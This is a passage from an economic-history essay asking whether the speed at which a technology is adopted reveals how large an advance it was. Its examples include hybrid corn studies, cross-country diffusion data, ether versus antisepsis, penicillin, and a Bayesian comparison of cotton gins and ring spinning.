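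| Ring spinning | Clear for coarse yarn, none for fine | Mills near looms | Mules were 81% of British spindles in 1913 | Fine yarn and working mules | No |
| Electric motor and telephone switch | Small until users reorganised | Factories needing little power; large exchanges | Some line shafts until 1962, last local operators until 1978 | Complementary investment | Not at introduction; productivity surged in the 1920s |
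| Football die and hybrid maize | About 1% of costs; a 60% average return before access costs | Nearly all football firms; farmers near suppliers | Most firms ignored the die for over a year; ordinary maize lasted decades | Piece rates; the cost of getting seed | No |
| Generative AI in firms | Large for writing code, smaller for finished software | Programmers above all | Three-quarters of American firms report no use in 2026 | Disputed: missing abilities or slow reorganisation | No |
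| AI in laboratories | Perhaps up to fourfold for engineers | Staff who write code | Most hand-written code went within about 15 months | Human review | Not on a broad index |

We can't rank the cases by delay, because the figures in the fourth column have different endpoints. The foot gin's seventy years run to its last users, while the liner's thirty-nine run only to the year when most passengers had switched.

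In nearly every case, the advantage differed between users, grew over time, or both. The Sialkot die came closest to giving everyone an equal gain. The cases differ more in what held people back from adopting. Only the field studies provide direct evidence that firms left a measured gain unused.

None of the eight cases combines slow adoption with an established large jump in value. The large jumps were in speed, and when firms ignored a measured gain, it was a modest one. The cases therefore don't show how often people take decades to adopt something enormously better for them. Economists who compare many places or technologies have come closer to an answer.

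### Hybrid corn and the speed of adoption

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in Iowa switched to hybrid seed so much earlier and faster than farmers in Alabama. He summarised each area's history with an S-shaped curve:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling at which it settles. The parameter b is the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Griliches fitted the curve to 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and counted adoption in an area as starting when it reached 10 per cent of its ceiling.

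| State | Start | Speed (b) | Years from 10 to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 10 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 13 | 80% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 9 | 80% |

Alabama's farmers started late mainly because suitable seed reached them late. Breeders had worked out a practical way to make hybrid seed by 1918, but they had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell most. If Alabama's delay is counted from 1918, its farmers appear reluctant for thirty years, but for most of that time they had no suitable seed to buy.

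Griliches argued that farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. Breeders believed that hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, usually given as 15 to 20 per cent, so good land would gain more bushels. A 20 per cent increase adds eight bushels to an acre that yielded 40, but only three to one that yielded 15. Griliches measured profitability either by an area's yield before hybrids or by the yield difference reported by farmers who grew both hybrid and ordinary corn. He combined each measure with the average corn acreage per farm, and either pair explained between 57 and 69 per cent of the variation in speed.

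He concluded that farmers had behaved much as profit-seekers would. Where they seemed not to, he predicted that closer study would show the change "was not as profitable as it appeared to be", which is the forecaster's inference stated as a general rule.

His evidence for the rule is weaker than the regressions suggest. He had three sets of figures on the yield advantage, and where he compared them he found no relationship. Farmers on poor corn land also tended to be poor, so he could not easily separate the effect of a small gain from that of a lack of money or schooling. In his analysis of year-to-year changes within Kansas, a simple time trend accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation, and profitability added only 1 to 4 percentage points.

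### Was hybrid seed worth buying at first?

Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, argues that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage before 1937. In Iowa field trials between 1926 and 1933, hybrid yields averaged only 9.3 per cent more than those of ordinary corn. On the average Iowa acre, which produced 38.2 bushels, that meant about 3.6 extra bushels, worth $1.14 at the Depression price of 32 cents a bushel. The seed for an acre cost about $2. Even the experienced farmers who ran the trials, with 61.3 bushels an acre, would have gained only about $1.82 an acre before paying for the seed.

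Sutch attributes early adoption largely to promotion. Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, and his department campaigned for hybrids. In the drought of 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa. Hybrid seed's share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points the following year. The seed companies put their profits into research, and the next varieties were better in normal years too.

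Not everyone paid the $2 list price, however. Wallace's company gave some farmers enough seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. On those terms, a farmer gained if the hybrid yielded any more at all. Some early users may therefore have gained from seed that was not worth its full price.

Drought also explains when districts adopted hybrids better than how quickly they did so. Across 44 districts, normal yields and the severity of the 1936 drought together account for 67 per cent of the variation in when hybrids reached 40 per cent of the acreage, but only about 13 per cent of the variation in how long a district took to go from 10 to 70 per cent.

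Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, point out that Griliches also left out changes in the price of seed. Hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary seed in the late 1930s but only 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s, so late adopters got a better deal even if the plants had not improved.

If Sutch is right, slow sales before 1936 were reasonable evidence that the seed was not yet worth its price. Griliches thought the seed was already better but farmers needed time to find that out. They disagree about when the gain appeared, but both expect farmers to respond to it. Neither studied a gain close to tenfold, because the seed's yield advantage was usually below 20 per cent outside droughts.

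### Comparisons across industries and countries

In 1961, the American economist Edwin Mansfield compared how twelve innovations spread among large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. In his model, as Sutch describes it, a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of the firms around it do, much as a disease spreads.

Mansfield's regression explained the speed of this process by the innovation's profitability and the cost of the investment relative to the firm's assets. He measured profitability by comparing how quickly the innovation paid for itself with the payback period that firms in the industry normally required. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that needed a larger investment relative to assets spread more slowly. The fit was extremely close, but he also gave each industry its own constant, so he was estimating six numbers from twelve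 innovations.

Mansfield's evidence supports the forecaster better than Griliches's does, because it compares one technology with another. If the relationship held for much larger gains, a machine that paid for itself in a week should spread very fast. But Mansfield studied ordinary industrial investments, and his data don't show whether the relationship holds for gains that large. He also chose innovations that large firms eventually adopted, which leaves out any that were profitable but never caught on.

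In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. They inferred the lags from the shape of each country's usage curve and did not measure how much users stood to gain, so a long lag could mean that a technology offered little, or that the country was poor and had no electricity to run it. The estimates also concern when a country began to use a technology, not when its people gave up the old one.

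Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds shorter delays within the United States too. On its trend line, the time a technology took to reach 70 per cent of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. The time to reach the first 10 per cent hardly changed.

Some of the fall may come from how Epoch AI chose the technologies. It included only those that had reached 70 per cent by 2005, when the data end. A product introduced in 1985 therefore had to reach that level within twenty years to be included, while one from 1905 had a century. Epoch AI says that this selection does not substantially change its conclusions, but it must have excluded some recent technologies that spread slowly.

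If delays really have shortened, a long delay today would be better evidence that a technology offers non-users little than the same delay was in the past. A planter in 1800 might never have seen a saw gin or met anyone who could repair one, whereas a firm that ignores a cheap, well-known program for thirty years has fewer such reasons for not using it.

### Does fast adoption show a jump?

A forecaster who infers small advances from slow adoption might also infer large ones from fast adoption. In surgery, the second inference is correct for ether but wrong in another case. The dentist William Morton gave a patient ether before an operation in Boston on 16 October 1846. Surgeons in London were using it by December, and it spread through much of Europe within months. Earlier patients had little more than alcohol or opium, so ether was a large and sudden advance in the control of pain.

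In 1867 the British surgeon Joseph Lister published his method of antisepsis, which used carbolic acid to kill germs in wounds and on instruments. Before he adopted it, 16 of his 35 amputation patients died (46 per cent), and afterwards 6 of 40 did (15 per cent). The groups were small and treated in different years, so the true effect may have been smaller. But a surgeon who believed even half of that improvement had a strong reason to try the method, and many surgeons still resisted it for a decade or more.

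Ether helped the surgeon as well as the patient, because a patient who lay still was much easier to operate on. Anyone in the room could see it work. Antisepsis gave surgeons extra work and irritated their hands, while its benefit was to prevent infections that would have appeared several days later. Many surgeons also doubted that germs caused infection at all. As with the cutters in Sialkot, the people who had to use the new method got little of the benefit despite bearing much of the burden.

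Lister's technique was also crude at first, and surgeons later replaced much of it with sterile instruments and clothing. Some of the delay therefore occurred because the method was unfinished. Even so, someone who judged the two advances by how fast they spread would have badly underestimated antisepsis.

The opposite error is to infer a discontinuity from rapid adoption or a reputation as a breakthrough. Doctors took up penicillin rapidly in the 1940s, and it is known as one of the great breakthroughs in medicine. AI Impacts looked for its effect on syphilis, an important early use, and Grace reports no discontinuity of more than ten years in American cases or deaths. Syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use.

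Among syphilis patients who completed treatment, penicillin does not appear to have been much more effective than the previous drug. It was far less unpleasant, so more people were likely to accept it. AI Impacts therefore also considered the full burden of treatment, including the suffering. It had no good figures for this, but judged that treatment was already improving so fast that penicillin did not clearly break the trend. The earlier drug had replaced mercury, and doctors had recently begun deliberately infecting patients with malaria to treat the disease. These findings cover only syphilis, and penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections.

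Fast adoption may only mean that switching is cheap. According to Epoch AI, half of eligible iPhones moved from one version of Apple's operating system to the next in about five weeks, though the update was free and routine rather than a leap in technology. Hybrid corn went from 10 to 90 per cent of Iowa's acreage in four years, though the gain in yield was modest. Griliches estimated that in Kansas the extra money spent on seed earned a return of 300 to 1,000 per cent, because the seed was a small expense compared with the crop.

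The same caution applies to ChatGPT, which about 10 per cent of Americans used weekly within two years of its release. Epoch AI's trend for household technologies would have predicted eight. But those technologies were mostly appliances and equipment that people had to buy, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT for free.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Neither speed nor slowness is enough to show how large an advantage was, but other observations can narrow the possibilities.

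| Observation | Small gain for everyone | Large gain for some | Friction | Method still improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts first | No strong pattern | Users whose work suits it | Users with credit, information or the right incentives | Users whose work the early version can do |
| New purchases | Many still buy the old type | Suited users buy the new type, others the old | Many buy the old type although the new would pay | The new type gains after each improvement |
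| Profit forgone by holdouts | Little | Little or none | A lot | Little at first |
| What changes their minds | Old equipment wears out | A version for their kind of work | A loan, a demonstration or different pay | A better version |

Measuring forgone profit is the most direct test, but it requires detailed cost data and can miss gains that firms could achieve only by changing together.

Records of new purchases are easier to find, and they avoid the problem of sunk capital, but they can be misleading if the old method has become cheaper in response to the new one.

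The identity of the first adopters is weaker evidence of what caused a delay. Large farms had more use for a reaper, but their owners could also borrow more easily, so early adoption by large farms fits both a size threshold and a shortage of credit. Whether people tried a method on a small scale before committing to it is also useful evidence. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time. This suggests that uncertainty caused some of the delay even where the gain was large. A farmer could resolve that uncertainty in one season, whereas a manufacturer could not so easily test part of a new factory.

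Corn is one of the few technologies for which historians can test early versions against later ones. In 1989 and 1990, researchers in Iowa planted 41 hybrids, introduced between 1934 and 1989, in adjacent fields. Sutch reports that yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of introduction. A farmer who waited from 1936 to 1946 adopted seed that yielded perhaps 12 bushels an acre more, so his delay in adopting the earlier seed is poor evidence about the later seed.

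### The same rule applied to two cases

An older technology's survival can be much stronger evidence in one case than in another. The table uses Bayes' rule to compare two cases. In the first, foot gins lasted into the 1860s, and the claim being tested is that Whitney's gin at least halved the full cost of cleaning upland cotton. In the second, Lancashire mills chose mules for about 96 per cent of their new fine-yarn capacity, and the claim is that rings at least halved the full cost of spinning such yarn. The probabilities in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

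| | Foot gins survive | Mills buy mules for fine yarn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this if the new machine halved the cost | 80% | 3% |
| Probability of this if it did not | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of a halving before the evidence | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of a halving after the evidence | 9% | 0.4% |

The foot gins are very weak evidence, because Sea Island planters had reason to keep them however well the saw gin cleaned upland cotton. The mills were buying new machines, had good access to rings and were spinning the yarn in question, so they would almost certainly have chosen rings if rings had halved their costs.

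Someone with a low opinion of Lancashire's managers could raise the 3 per cent to 30. The probability of a halving would then be about 3.6 per cent, still well below its starting value. But French and German mills stopped buying rings at nearly the same yarn fineness, which makes that opinion hard to defend.

### How the choice of cases distorts the picture

Famous inventions are a poor sample for estimating how often technological discontinuities occur. Grace found only a loose connection between an invention's fame and whether it caused a discontinuity. Whitney's cotton gin is famous, for example, but two obscure earlier gins appear to have caused larger jumps. Grace at first thought discontinuities were rare because good examples were hard to find. More systematic work later found many in places where AI Impacts was not particularly looking for them.

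Long survivals attract attention for a different reason: people want to explain the delay. Suppose the old method lingered after 700 of 1,000 inventions and vanished quickly after the other 300. If historians write about half of the slow cases and a tenth of the quick ones, a reader will find 350 slow cases and 30 quick ones, and slow replacement will seem to happen 92 per cent of the time instead of 70. If large jumps are more common among the quick cases, the reader will also underestimate how often large jumps occur.

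The cases compared here are subject to selection bias. Economists returned to the ring frame and the electric motor because their slow spread was puzzling. The Sialkot experiment is a partial exception, since the researchers expected the die to spread quickly and were surprised when it did not. But the experiment might have attracted less notice if every firm had adopted the die at once.

Statistical studies also select their cases. Researchers can fit a complete S-curve only to a technology that spread, such as hybrid corn, so these studies leave out machines that a few firms bought and then abandoned. Their estimates show how long successful technologies take to spread, but not how often users permanently reject valuable ones.

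A fairer sample would begin with a list compiled without regard to outcome, such as every new machine a trade journal announced in a given year. Researchers would then record what each machine, including those that failed, saved its users and how long its predecessor lasted. The order books of the British textile-machine makers come close to this for a single industry, because they record purchases of both rings and mules.
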